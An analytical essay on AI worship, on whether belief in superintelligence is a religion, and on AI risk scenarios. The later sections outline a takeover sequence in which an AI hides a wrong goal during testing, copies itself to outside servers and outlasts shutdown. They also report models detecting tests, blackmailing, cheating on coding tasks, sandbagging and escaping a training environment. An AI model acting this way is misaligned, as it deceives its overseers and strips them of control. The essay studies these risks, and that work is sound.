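Worship of AI appears to be very rare. The largest group anyone has given a figure for is Levandowski's, with a couple of thousand people, and the evidence of users who think a chatbot is divine comes mainly from individual stories. Even Prohl (2026), a religion scholar who thinks AI has already become a religion, says in *AI and Religion* that this is "not because people worship machines". No large survey seems to have asked people whether they pray to an AI system, so worship could be more common than it appears.

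Spiritual consultation probably involves millions of people, most of whom are looking for help with a faith they already have.

Deference is much more common than worship, but how common depends on what researchers count. In January 2026, Anthropic reported on about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In roughly one in 3,900, users treated Claude as an authority over them to a degree the researchers considered severe. The researchers were looking for obvious submission. Participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment deferred less visibly: they asked a question, copied down the wrong answer and went on to the next puzzle.

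## The charge that belief in superhuman AI is itself a religion

Some critics say that people who expect superintelligence belong to a religion, even if they call themselves atheists. They include both people who hope superintelligence will save humanity and people who fear it will kill everyone. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* describes the two groups as cults that arose by accident from science fiction. Both expect a "singularity", the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and start improving themselves.

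### Salvation by computer

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci drew on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life, and concentrated on the popular books of the roboticist Hans Moravec and of Ray Kurzweil. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, reduce the outlook of these books to four beliefs: that the mind is separate from the body, that people are miserable because their bodies learn slowly and then die, that a glorious world of computation will put this right, and that people will enter it by "uploading", or copying their minds into machines.

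Ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end times, such as Revelation, have parallels with belief in superhuman AI. In these writings, the world is full of evil, God is about to defeat it, and the faithful will live forever in a new kingdom with glorified bodies. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) finds a counterpart even to the resurrection of the dead. Moravec and Kurzweil expect future computers to simulate dead people so accurately that the copies will be as good as the originals.

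It is less clear how many engineers believe this. In Geraci's survey, 30 per cent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one book of this kind, but that doesn't show they believed what they read. When he visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed these ideas.

Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, adds prophets and a hell to the comparison in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an article from his 2024 book *Tech Agnostic*. Besides Anthony Levandowski's church, he describes Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon and a leading theologian of Mormon transhumanism. Cannon told him that the resurrection of the dead and the singularity are "the same thing".

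Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, divides end-times stories into six stages and finds all of them in talk about AI:

1. The present world is flawed, because human bodies and minds are.
2. A prophecy announces that AI will free people from these limits.
3. A time of trouble follows, in which people lose their jobs.
4. Humanity's survival is at stake, because a superintelligence may not share human values.
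5. A saviour steps in, in this case the researcher who solves alignment.
6. Paradise arrives, with abundance for all and endless life in digital form.

Thelot finds all six stages partly by combining one group's hopes with another group's fears. Thelot also says that in both kinds of story, catastrophe must come before paradise. That is true of Revelation, but people who warn about AI want to prevent the catastrophe, and many of them would be happy if the singularity never came either.

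Thelot's question about who will be saved is more useful. Uploading a mind or moving to another planet would probably be expensive, so the rich might escape and leave everyone else behind. This is a good political objection to such plans, and it doesn't depend on their resemblance to Christianity.

### Roko's basilisk

The example that critics most often cite began in 2010 as a post on LessWrong, a forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A user called Roko argued that a sufficiently powerful AI would have a reason to torture anyone who had imagined it but had not helped to build it, since the threat might make people build it sooner. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument was supposed to put people in danger.

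Epstein calls this "AI hell". In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Beth Singler compares it with Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because so much is at stake if he exists.

Epstein presents the basilisk as a larger and more influential belief than Levandowski's church, but he doesn't say how many people believe it. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, most users rejected the argument. They pointed out that once the AI existed, torturing people for their past decisions would waste resources and gain it nothing. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the subject for several years, which made it famous and led outsiders to assume that the forum believed it. Roko had offered the argument as a reason not to build that kind of AI.

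*I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* uses the basilisk to discredit *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. But the superintelligence in their book is indifferent to people and doesn't judge anyone, and those who helped to build it die with everyone else. The book therefore offers believers no reward, which would be unusual for a religion.

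### Shape, motive and truth

Critics who find these parallels may conclude that the belief is structured like a religious one, that people hold it for religious reasons, or that it is false. They often treat these three conclusions as one, although each needs different evidence.

A critic can show that the belief resembles religion just by comparing texts, as Geraci does convincingly for Moravec and Kurzweil. Showing that people hold it for religious reasons requires knowing why they believe it. Cannon says that his reasons are religious. Yudkowsky told John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he isn't religious and that humanity should just say "Oops" about religion and move on. His answer doesn't settle the matter, because people can keep habits of thought from a religion they have rejected, but neither does the resemblance.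 In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a correspondent tells Metz, a journalist writing about these circles, that the analogy with religion does not adequately explain what believers in the singularity are thinking.

A critic needs evidence about AI to show that the belief is false, and Thelot doesn't provide it. Thelot compares the warnings with older prophecies and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy and are "more interesting as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". This comparison doesn't show that the warnings are wrong, because a warning can express an ancient anxiety and still be correct.

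Several true beliefs in the history of science would fail Thelot's test. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun from a single point. Some physicists disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis, but later observations supported it. Johannes Kepler was right that the planets go round the sun, and he had religious reasons for putting it at the centre, since he saw it as an image of God the Father.

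The inference would also let people dismiss too much. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* points out that opponents of the climate movement call its scientists fanatics in much the same way. Temperature measurements show whether the planet is warming, regardless of how fervent the scientists are.

A better version of Thelot's argument relies on the record of past predictions that the world would end. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates. The world has not ended, so perhaps people should give little credit to the next prediction. This is a fair reason to be cautious, but such a list could never include a correct prediction, because nobody would be left to add it. Most of its entries also rest on scripture or visions, so they tell us little about predictions based on how a machine works.

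The resemblance is also weaker evidence against the belief than it seems, because true warnings follow the same pattern. A volcanologist who tells a town to evacuate predicts a disaster and offers a way to be saved and a better life afterwards. Suppose somebody gives a warning a 20 per cent chance of being true, and thinks that 90 per cent of false warnings and 70 per cent of true ones sound like end-times stories. Out of 100 such warnings, 20 would be true, of which 14 would sound religious, and 80 would be false, of which 72 would sound religious. A warning that sounds religious would therefore have a 14 in 86 chance of being true, or about 16 per cent, down from 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the drop will be small whenever true and false warnings are about equally likely to sound religious.

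Predictions that sound less religious have not always been more accurate. According to Geraci, nearly all the contributors to a 2008 special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* thought a machine equal to the human brain was at least centuries away. Eighteen years later, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Kurzweil's critics badly underestimated the pace of progress, though he may still be wrong about mind uploading and immortality.

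Geraci does not claim that the religious shape of the predictions makes them false. He says he is interested in their influence "whether or not they are plausible", and in an interview with AI and Faith he again sets aside the question of how likely they are.

### Why the label need not be an insult

The charge works as an insult only for people who already think religions are false. Joseph Hutchinson, the Baptist pastor who preached about AI and the end times, would hardly accept that a belief is mistaken because it promises salvation and warns of judgement. He might say that AI enthusiasts have the wrong saviour, which is also A. G. Elrod's complaint. To support that complaint, a Christian has to argue about which saviour deserves trust.

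Scholars of religion object to the insult for another reason. Suzanne van Geuns, in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age*, criticizes the philosopher Émile Torres for using "secular religion" to expose AI's promoters as frauds. She writes that the term is "not a gotcha but a guidepost", because it directs attention to places where people expect a better future and feel bound to bring it about. Her example is Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" and in 1904 hoped that eugenics would become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". Eugenics made false claims and encouraged cruelty, and a critic can object to both without deciding whether it was a religion.

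Geraci, who is more cheerful, told AI and Faith that people combine religion and technology because they resist the idea that the world has no purpose. He called this "a perfectly okay response", but added that some of the combinations do harm. He also joked that a scholar of religion may see religion everywhere, as a man with a hammer sees nails. This is a real problem because Geraci defines religion very broadly, as the way people work out what it means to be human in relation to what is above and below them. That definition would include a good deal of philosophy and some science fiction, and it might include a debate about animal rights.

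### Checking for motives, pressure and safe predictions

The resemblance does give people a reason to look for faults common in religious movements, though these are also common in political parties and investment firms. One is believing what is comforting. Epstein says that Kurzweil takes hundreds of pills and supplements a day in the hope of living until the machines arrive. Someone in that position would want them to arrive soon. Researchers could test for this by checking whether forecasters tend to choose dates just inside their own expected lifetimes.

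Fear of AI can also be attractive, because trying to save the world is important work. And people who build AI have an obvious motive to believe it is safe.

Another possible fault is group pressure. *Roko's basilisk*, an encyclopedia article, quotes Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, an organization close to Yudkowsky's circle. Speaking about the Zizians, a small breakaway group whom American authorities have linked to several killings, Salamon said that the belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody is already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Her remark deserves attention because she is an insider. People who think everything depends on one event may feel that it justifies almost anything, or may be afraid to voice doubts. But the Zizians are a handful of people, and their crimes are not evidence of what a superintelligence would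 do.

The most common accusation is that nothing could prove the predictions wrong. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* asks Yudkowsky for a date by which he would admit that he was wrong. It compares him with Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who predicted disaster from overpopulation and later conceded only that he had got the dates wrong. The request is reasonable for anyone who gives a date, as the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did in 1993 when he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023. But Yudkowsky and Soares predict what will happen *if* anyone builds superintelligence, so the passing years don't count against them until someone does.

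Vague definitions can also keep a prediction from being proved wrong. Internet of Bugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, complains about ambiguous definitions and says the doomers' claims are not based in reality. The complaint about definitions is fair, but it applies just as much to companies that promise AGI without saying how anyone would recognize it.

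Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, make the most careful case that the predictions cannot be falsified. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they call Yudkowsky and Soares's method "more theology than science". They mean that Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about an all-powerful being that nobody has seen, and make no predictions about weaker systems that could prove them wrong. They would not call belief in a flat Earth theological, even though it is wrong, because it at least starts from observation.

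Part of this complaint is justified. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Yet they treat AI models' blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks as evidence for their theory. Unless they can describe some good behaviour that would count against the theory, nothing AI models do could disprove it.

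But Barnett and colleagues also argue that the evidence contradicts the theory. They say that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting murder, and that blackmail and cheating are human faults, whereas the theory predicts alien ones. If these observations count against the theory, it is testable after all. Their own optimism has a similar problem. They expect developers to keep AI safe by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them. This has worked for many problems in chatbots, but nobody has tried it on a system that can resist being fixed.

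People who worry about AI can therefore reply that their case consists of arguments and experiments, which anyone can check for mistakes. A prophet's vision is much harder to check in this way. For example, The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, but argues that Yudkowsky and Soares do not properly defend several of their other assumptions.

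Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) describes a 2016 talk in which the programmer Maciej Cegłowski called the fear of AI "Religion 2.0" and said that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment". His objection was stronger then, because there was little to test. Researchers have since trained an agent that learned the wrong goal in a coin game and caught models failing arithmetic tests on purpose. These experiments test some of the steps in the argument that a superintelligence might kill people, but they don't show that it would.

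### Hanson's list of predictable errors

The economist Robin Hanson makes a version of the charge that is easier to check in *AGI Is Sacred* (2022). He argues that people idealize whatever they hold sacred, seeing it as purer, more unified and more lasting than ordinary things, and that they dislike calculating about it. He thinks Christians did this to God, whom they came to describe as perfect in every respect, and he thinks people who discuss AI risk have done it to AGI.

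*Sacred values of future AIs* explains the psychology behind this. The sociologist Émile Durkheim thought that sacred things hold a group together. Hanson adds that people think about nearby things in detail and distant things in the abstract. A patient thinking about the side effects of a treatment may therefore disagree with a healthy friend thinking about the value of medicine. A group can agree more easily if all its members look at what they value from a distance, but then they will miss the details.

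Hanson lists thirteen assumptions that he thinks people make about AGI for this reason. He expects AI to be more ordinary, with rival organizations owning many specialized systems that improve fairly steadily and go out of date like other software. The table compares five of the assumptions with AI at the end of 2026.

| Assumption about AGI | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| One system is far ahead of all others | The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart |
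| It is general, not specialized | The same models write code, hold conversations and work as agents |
| Its values sit in a separate part that never changes | Training adjusts a vast quantity of numbers, and nobody can simply read a model's values from them |
| It can deceive anyone | Some models deceive their testers, but researchers have caught them doing it |
| It arrives too suddenly for trial and error | Progress has sped up sharply because AI helps to build its successors, but companies still release and correct one model after another |

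Hanson has done well on rivalry and on the separate values, and badly on specialization. The other two cases are mixed, partly because researchers cannot count the deceptions they have missed.

Even where an assumption about AI is wrong, reverence may not be the cause. Physicists often begin with a frictionless surface because it makes the calculations easier, and people who write about AI may imagine a single, perfectly consistent machine for the same reason. One way to tell simplification from reverence is to see whether they give up the assumption when someone shows that it affects the answer.

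Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that their demand for strict monitoring of computer chips depends on the danger coming from a single superintelligence that no other system could watch or oppose. If there are many rival systems, some might be able to guard the others. But correcting a simplified assumption about AI does not always make it look safer. If a model's values did sit in a separate part that never changed, developers could inspect that part before releasing the model and would have much less to worry about.

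## What the idol comparison explains and misses about AI risk

To find out what a model is likely to do, researchers have to study the model itself, not its admirers' beliefs. But those beliefs can also be dangerous, because admirers decide how carefully to check an AI system and how much control to give it. The idol comparison should therefore explain some dangers better than others. Researchers take at least three seriously: a takeover by a system with the wrong goal, a gradual handover of decisions to systems that work well, and rule by a few people who own obedient machines.

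### A takeover without worshippers

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a catastrophe requires neither a conscious machine nor a hostile one. They trace a chain in which an AI system does something harmful, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and nothing afterwards repairs the damage. If the trouble began with misalignment as Bengio and colleagues describe it, a takeover might go like this:

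1. Developers train a system that learns a slightly wrong goal, and their tests don't reveal the difference.
2. A company puts the system in charge of its cloud computing and lets it run programs and spend money.
3. The system behaves well whenever it seems to be under test, because the company would retrain it if anyone noticed the wrong goal.
4. It copies itself to computers that the company doesn't control.
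5. Staff discover the problem and switch off the original, but the copies keep running.
6. The copies gain so much money and influence that people can no longer remove them.

Researchers have seen parts of this sequence. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and that in one laboratory study a model copied what it took to be its own code to new servers. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still judged that AI was not capable enough to escape human control. A month later, an OpenAI agent got out of its closed training environment. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step in such a sequence needs its own evidence, and one escape doesn't show that an AI system could keep power afterwards.

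Nobody in this story reveres the system. The staff may dislike it and have bought it only because it was cheap. A critic of idols would look for danger where devotion is strongest, so they would have no particular reason to look at this case.

The comparison is more useful for understanding the people who build and release such systems. Developers who expected a superintelligence to save humanity might treat a worrying test result as an annoying delay. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that people might deliberately release highly independent AI systems, and reverence is one possible motive. Levenstrong (2026), in *Made In Our Own Image*, recalls sitting in his own church while a former interim head of OpenAI declared that humanity is giving birth to a new species. Someone who believed that might think it cruel to keep such a system confined. But greed, haste and fear of a rival could also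 lead people to release these systems, and those motives are probably more common.

The comparison does not explain how the system got its wrong goal. Douglas Wilson, a Reformed pastor in Idaho, comes closest to explaining this in *AI-dolatry*. He thinks atheists are trying to create a god, and that it will "bear the imprint of its creator". Because that creator is sinful, he expects the machine to be demon-possessed. Chancey's article for The Gospel Coalition makes the point more soberly, saying that AI amplifies the prejudices and tendency to deceive that people have put into its training data.

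There is some truth in this, since a model trained on human writing can learn from the many lies in it. But bad aims don't come only from bad people. The agent in the coin game had not inherited anyone's greed or pride, and more virtuous engineers who trained it the same way would have got the same result. To prevent it, the engineers needed to move the coin around during training.

### Decisions handed over one at a time

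Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. They begin by observing that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because both need people to run. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour.

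Suppose AI learns to do most of this work better and more cheaply. A firm that lets AI make its decisions gains an advantage over firms that keep people in charge, so the cautious firms must copy it or close. Workers earn a smaller share of the economy's income, and businesses focus less on what workers want to buy. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to oil states, which can ignore their people more easily because they don't depend on taxing them. People also get more of their news, entertainment and even friendship from AI, which influences what they ask of their governments.

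Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state share out the profits from AI would only move the problem, because citizens would depend on the government for income and lose the influence they have as taxpayers. Their scenario could happen even if each AI system did what its owner asked. In the milder version, people stay rich but no longer have much say in anything. In the worst version, machines make more profitable use of land and energy, people can't afford what they need to live, and humanity may die out.

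*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That is a strong assumption, because people who have lost their jobs can still vote, at least for a while, and might vote to slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence the public and the state, so the outcome would depend partly on how early people noticed what was happening.

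The idol comparison fits this danger best. People who let AI decide for them are following it, much as the Israelites wanted something to go before them. There is also some evidence for Howland's version of the psalmist's warning, that people who let machines think for them lose the habit of thinking. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. Jonathan Barlow, a historical theologian, writes in Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* that people tend to hand over judgement and conscience until they become "an atrophied node of our own artifact".

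Some evidence also suggests that people's attitudes to AI matter. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people who thought well of AI were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes. A critic of idols would have predicted this, though thinking well of a machine falls far short of revering it. People also corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took more effort, which is easier to explain by laziness than by reverence.

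The comparison leaves out competition, which causes most of the harm in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. A factory owner may distrust AI, pray every morning, and still put AI in charge of her factory because her competitor has done so. Convincing her that AI is not a god would not change her decision, because she never thought it was. The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God What Could We Demand of It* distinguishes two kinds of blind acceptance: resignation because nobody can control AI, and celebration of its arrival like the Second Coming. Idolatry describes the celebration well, but people could lose control just as thoroughly through resignation.

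A critic of idols would advise the factory owner to keep using her own judgement, but she may go bankrupt if she is the only one who does. The Hebrew Bible's Sabbath, a weekly day of rest, is a better answer to her problem because it applies to everyone. When Nehemiah found merchants trading in Jerusalem on the Sabbath, he had the city gates shut, so traders who kept the Sabbath no longer lost customers to those who didn't. A law that reserved certain decisions for people would work similarly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest such laws, but they expect companies to look for ways round them. Countries without such laws may also grow richer and stronger.

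### A few people with obedient machines

Kulveit and colleagues also explain how AI could free rulers from needing the people they rule. Every government so far has depended on soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders and have relatives among the population. A ruler who treats people too badly risks a mutiny or a revolution. AI systems could watch the population, predict protests and do the fighting. If the ruler could control them, they would not take bribes, refuse orders out of conscience or build their own following.

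The people in charge could be company owners rather than a government. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant imagined people handing over most of their decisions to AI tools owned by two companies. The owners would gain enormous influence without seizing anything. Aligning the tools better with the owners' wishes would not help, because human misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as intended, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out.

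A critic of idols would expect such rulers to encourage reverence for their machines, as Jeroboam did for his calves. Similarly, in the Book of Daniel, King Nebuchadnezzar orders everyone to bow to a huge golden statue. Modern rulers might find reverence useful, since people who believe a system is never wrong will complain less. But they don't need reverence to use force, since an armed drone works just as well against people who hate it.

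The comparison also helps explain the rulers' motives. Luther counted power among the things people make into gods, and a group that would enslave a country to get power surely fits his description. But their idol would be power, and AI would be their means of getting it, so they would be just as guilty of idolatry if they had used an army instead.

The biblical response to a ruler's idol is to refuse to bow. Three Jews refuse to worship Nebuchadnezzar's statue and survive his furnace by a miracle. In the first chapter of Exodus, two midwives ignore Pharaoh's order to kill newborn Hebrew boys. They frustrate his plan for a while because he needs them to carry it out, but a Pharaoh with machines that could do the killing would not have needed them. People who refuse to serve a tyrant may still be doing the right thing, but they lose most of their power to stop him once he can manage without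 them. Refusal is most effective while the tyrant still needs engineers to build the machines.

A ruler who replaced his soldiers with AI would also have nobody to send against the AI if it stopped obeying him. Rule by a few people could then turn into an AI takeover. Because his subjects were already captives, Augustine's warning that a man may become the captive of a god he has made would apply more to the ruler than to them.

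### Worship and revolt can happen together

James McGrath, a New Testament scholar, worries less about AI rebelling than about people treating it as divine. He introduced *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (2026) with the words "This Is Not Skynet", a reference to the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and directed attention instead to "the Humans Holding the Keys". An article in the National Catholic Reporter similarly suggests the greatest threat for now may be that more and more people treat AI as godlike, while godlike AI itself remains hypothetical.

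McGrath has good reason to warn people against taking their picture of AI from a film. But people could revere AI and also lose control of it, and a takeover would not require a godlike machine. A system mainly needs to be good with computers to survive an attempt to switch it off, and AI agents showed considerable skill with them when they attacked Hugging Face in July. The people who control AI systems could also lose that control.

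It is also unclear whether treating AI as divine is the larger danger at present. Few people worship AI in the strict sense, if that is what McGrath means. If he includes deference, his concern is much like Kulveit and colleagues', and the evidence for it is stronger. For example, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes AI assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that depend on the user's values. Users seem to have followed these scripts word for word.

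Each danger can also make the other worse. People who are sure that a system is wise will check it less, so they are less likely to discover a hidden goal. A system with such a goal would benefit from encouraging their trust. Safety researchers therefore have a reason to discourage reverence for AI, even if they have no view about God. Someone who shares McGrath's worry also has a reason to support safety tests, because evidence that a system deceives people is a good argument against revering it.

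### A reason that does not depend on the odds

People usually argue for restraint by estimating the chance of disaster, but nobody has a reliable way to decide between the estimates. One participant in the survey of 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent under business as usual and 5 per cent with practical precautions, partly because of gradual disempowerment. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually give up control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result.

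Elrod's objection in Christianity Today (2025) doesn't depend on the odds of disaster. If people owe their final trust to God, it is wrong to put that trust in a machine whether the chance of disaster is 50 per cent or zero. In this respect, his objection resembles a marriage vow, which requires a husband to be faithful even when he is unlikely to be caught cheating.

A duty that doesn't depend on the level of risk has a real advantage when the people who estimate the risk have something to gain. An executive who wants to release a model has a motive to believe that the risk has fallen from 10 per cent to 5, and outsiders may be unable to check. But he can't use the lower figure to argue someone out of such a duty. People without religious beliefs sometimes reason this way too. Many would insist that a human judge preside over a murder trial even if a machine convicted fewer innocent people.

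The objection that building superhuman AI is idolatry holds at any level of risk, so it can't help people respond to changes in the risk. Knowing that idolatry is wrong won't help a government choose between a six-week delay and a ten-year ban, or decide which companies to inspect if it has enough inspectors for only three of the twelve it is worried about. The objection also won't persuade citizens who don't believe in God, and they have to live with the government's decision too.

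A more serious problem is that Elrod gives people a reason not to trust AI too much, but they can build it without trusting it at all. An engineer may regard her model as dangerous, put all her hope in God, and release the model anyway because her employer wants the money. She has not made an idol of it, but she may still have helped to cause a disaster. Elrod could condemn her for greed or recklessness, but the charge of recklessness would again depend on the odds of disaster.

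A critic who wants to rule out building superintelligence as idolatry would have to show that building it is idolatrous in itself. Elrod doesn't claim this, since he would accept AGI in its proper place. His argument is therefore much stronger on how far people should trust AI than on whether they should build it. Even if a believer is completely certain about how far to trust AI, that doesn't justify equal certainty that disaster is coming.

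### Grinding the calf or putting it to work

In *AI-dolatry*, Wilson thinks that believers should destroy only some idols, such as a statue of the god Baal, as Moses destroyed the golden calf. The New Testament calls greed idolatry but still expects people to handle money after they repent, so they have to demote it "to its proper place" instead. Wilson puts AI in the same group as money, though he warns that it will be "extraordinarily slippery" unless churches first reform their worship.

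To explain his worry, Wilson describes asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to play the God of evangelical theology. It spoke as God for a paragraph, then offered to drop the role whenever he liked. Wilson complains that Grok's makers built in limits against helping with crimes but none against impersonating God. Many Christians would want such a limit, but it would apply to what the chatbot says, and a system can be dangerous without claiming to be God.

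Barlow also wants people to keep AI as a servant. He points out that the Israelites built God's tabernacle with treasure taken from Egypt, and hopes Christians can put AI to similarly good use. He suggests that people might avoid personal pronouns for AI, or exclude it from some parts of life, to keep the difference between maker and machine clear. Levenstrong calls it "a demotion" to say that people make AI in their own image, because people are made in God's image and are not God.

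Most of these proposals lower AI's rank, but a system with a low rank can still have a great deal of power, just as a minister who bows to the king may run the country. Money is much easier to demote than AI. A rich woman who repents can give her fortune away, whereas an AI system might hide, copy itself or persuade its owner to delay giving it up.

An AI system is harder to demote when it outperforms the people who oversee it. For example, suppose an AI system and a doctor each say whether 1,000 patients have a certain disease. Suppose also that the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and the doctor 80 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

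| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 720 patients | 180 patients |
| AI wrong | 80 patients | 20 patients |

The doctor and the AI disagree about 260 patients. If she always overrules it, she corrects 80 of its mistakes and adds 180 of her own, so 100 more patients get a wrong diagnosis. If she never overrules it, her final say has no effect on the diagnoses. She can improve on the AI's results only if she has some way to tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about.

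People can keep real authority over a system that outperforms them when its answers are easier to check than to find, as AlphaEvolve's method of multiplication was. Nobody can check a country's thirty-year economic plan so easily, so a finance minister who calls AI only a tool may in practice be signing whatever it recommends.

A system can also outperform people without having any power over them. Chess programs have been better than the best human players for about twenty years, but they have not taken control of anything because they only choose chess moves. Bengio and colleagues list three things that affect how much harm a system could do in a given setting: the importance of what it works with, the resources it can reach, and the actions it is permitted to take. People can take power away from a very capable system by restricting all three. This works only while the system cannot get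 around the restrictions and its owners are willing to give up the extra money it could earn them with more freedom. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners will remain willing, and expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly temporary measures.

A dangerous AI system can be harder to destroy than the golden calf, which was a single object in one place. A model may have copies in several countries by the time anyone decides to delete it. Not building the system would be more reliable, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for waiting until scientists agree that it is safe.

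Wilson seems to sort idols by whether they have a lawful use. By that standard, a superintelligence that nobody could control would still belong with money, because it could cure diseases. A better question for deciding whether to build a machine is whether people could take back the powers they give it. A company can do this with a chatbot that runs only on its own computers. If a system could hide its aims and spread copies of itself, the company might not be able to take its powers back, and should not build it even if nobody would ever worship it. To find out which kind of system it has, the company would need to test it under tight restrictions before giving it any powers, and stop if the tests could not show which kind it was.
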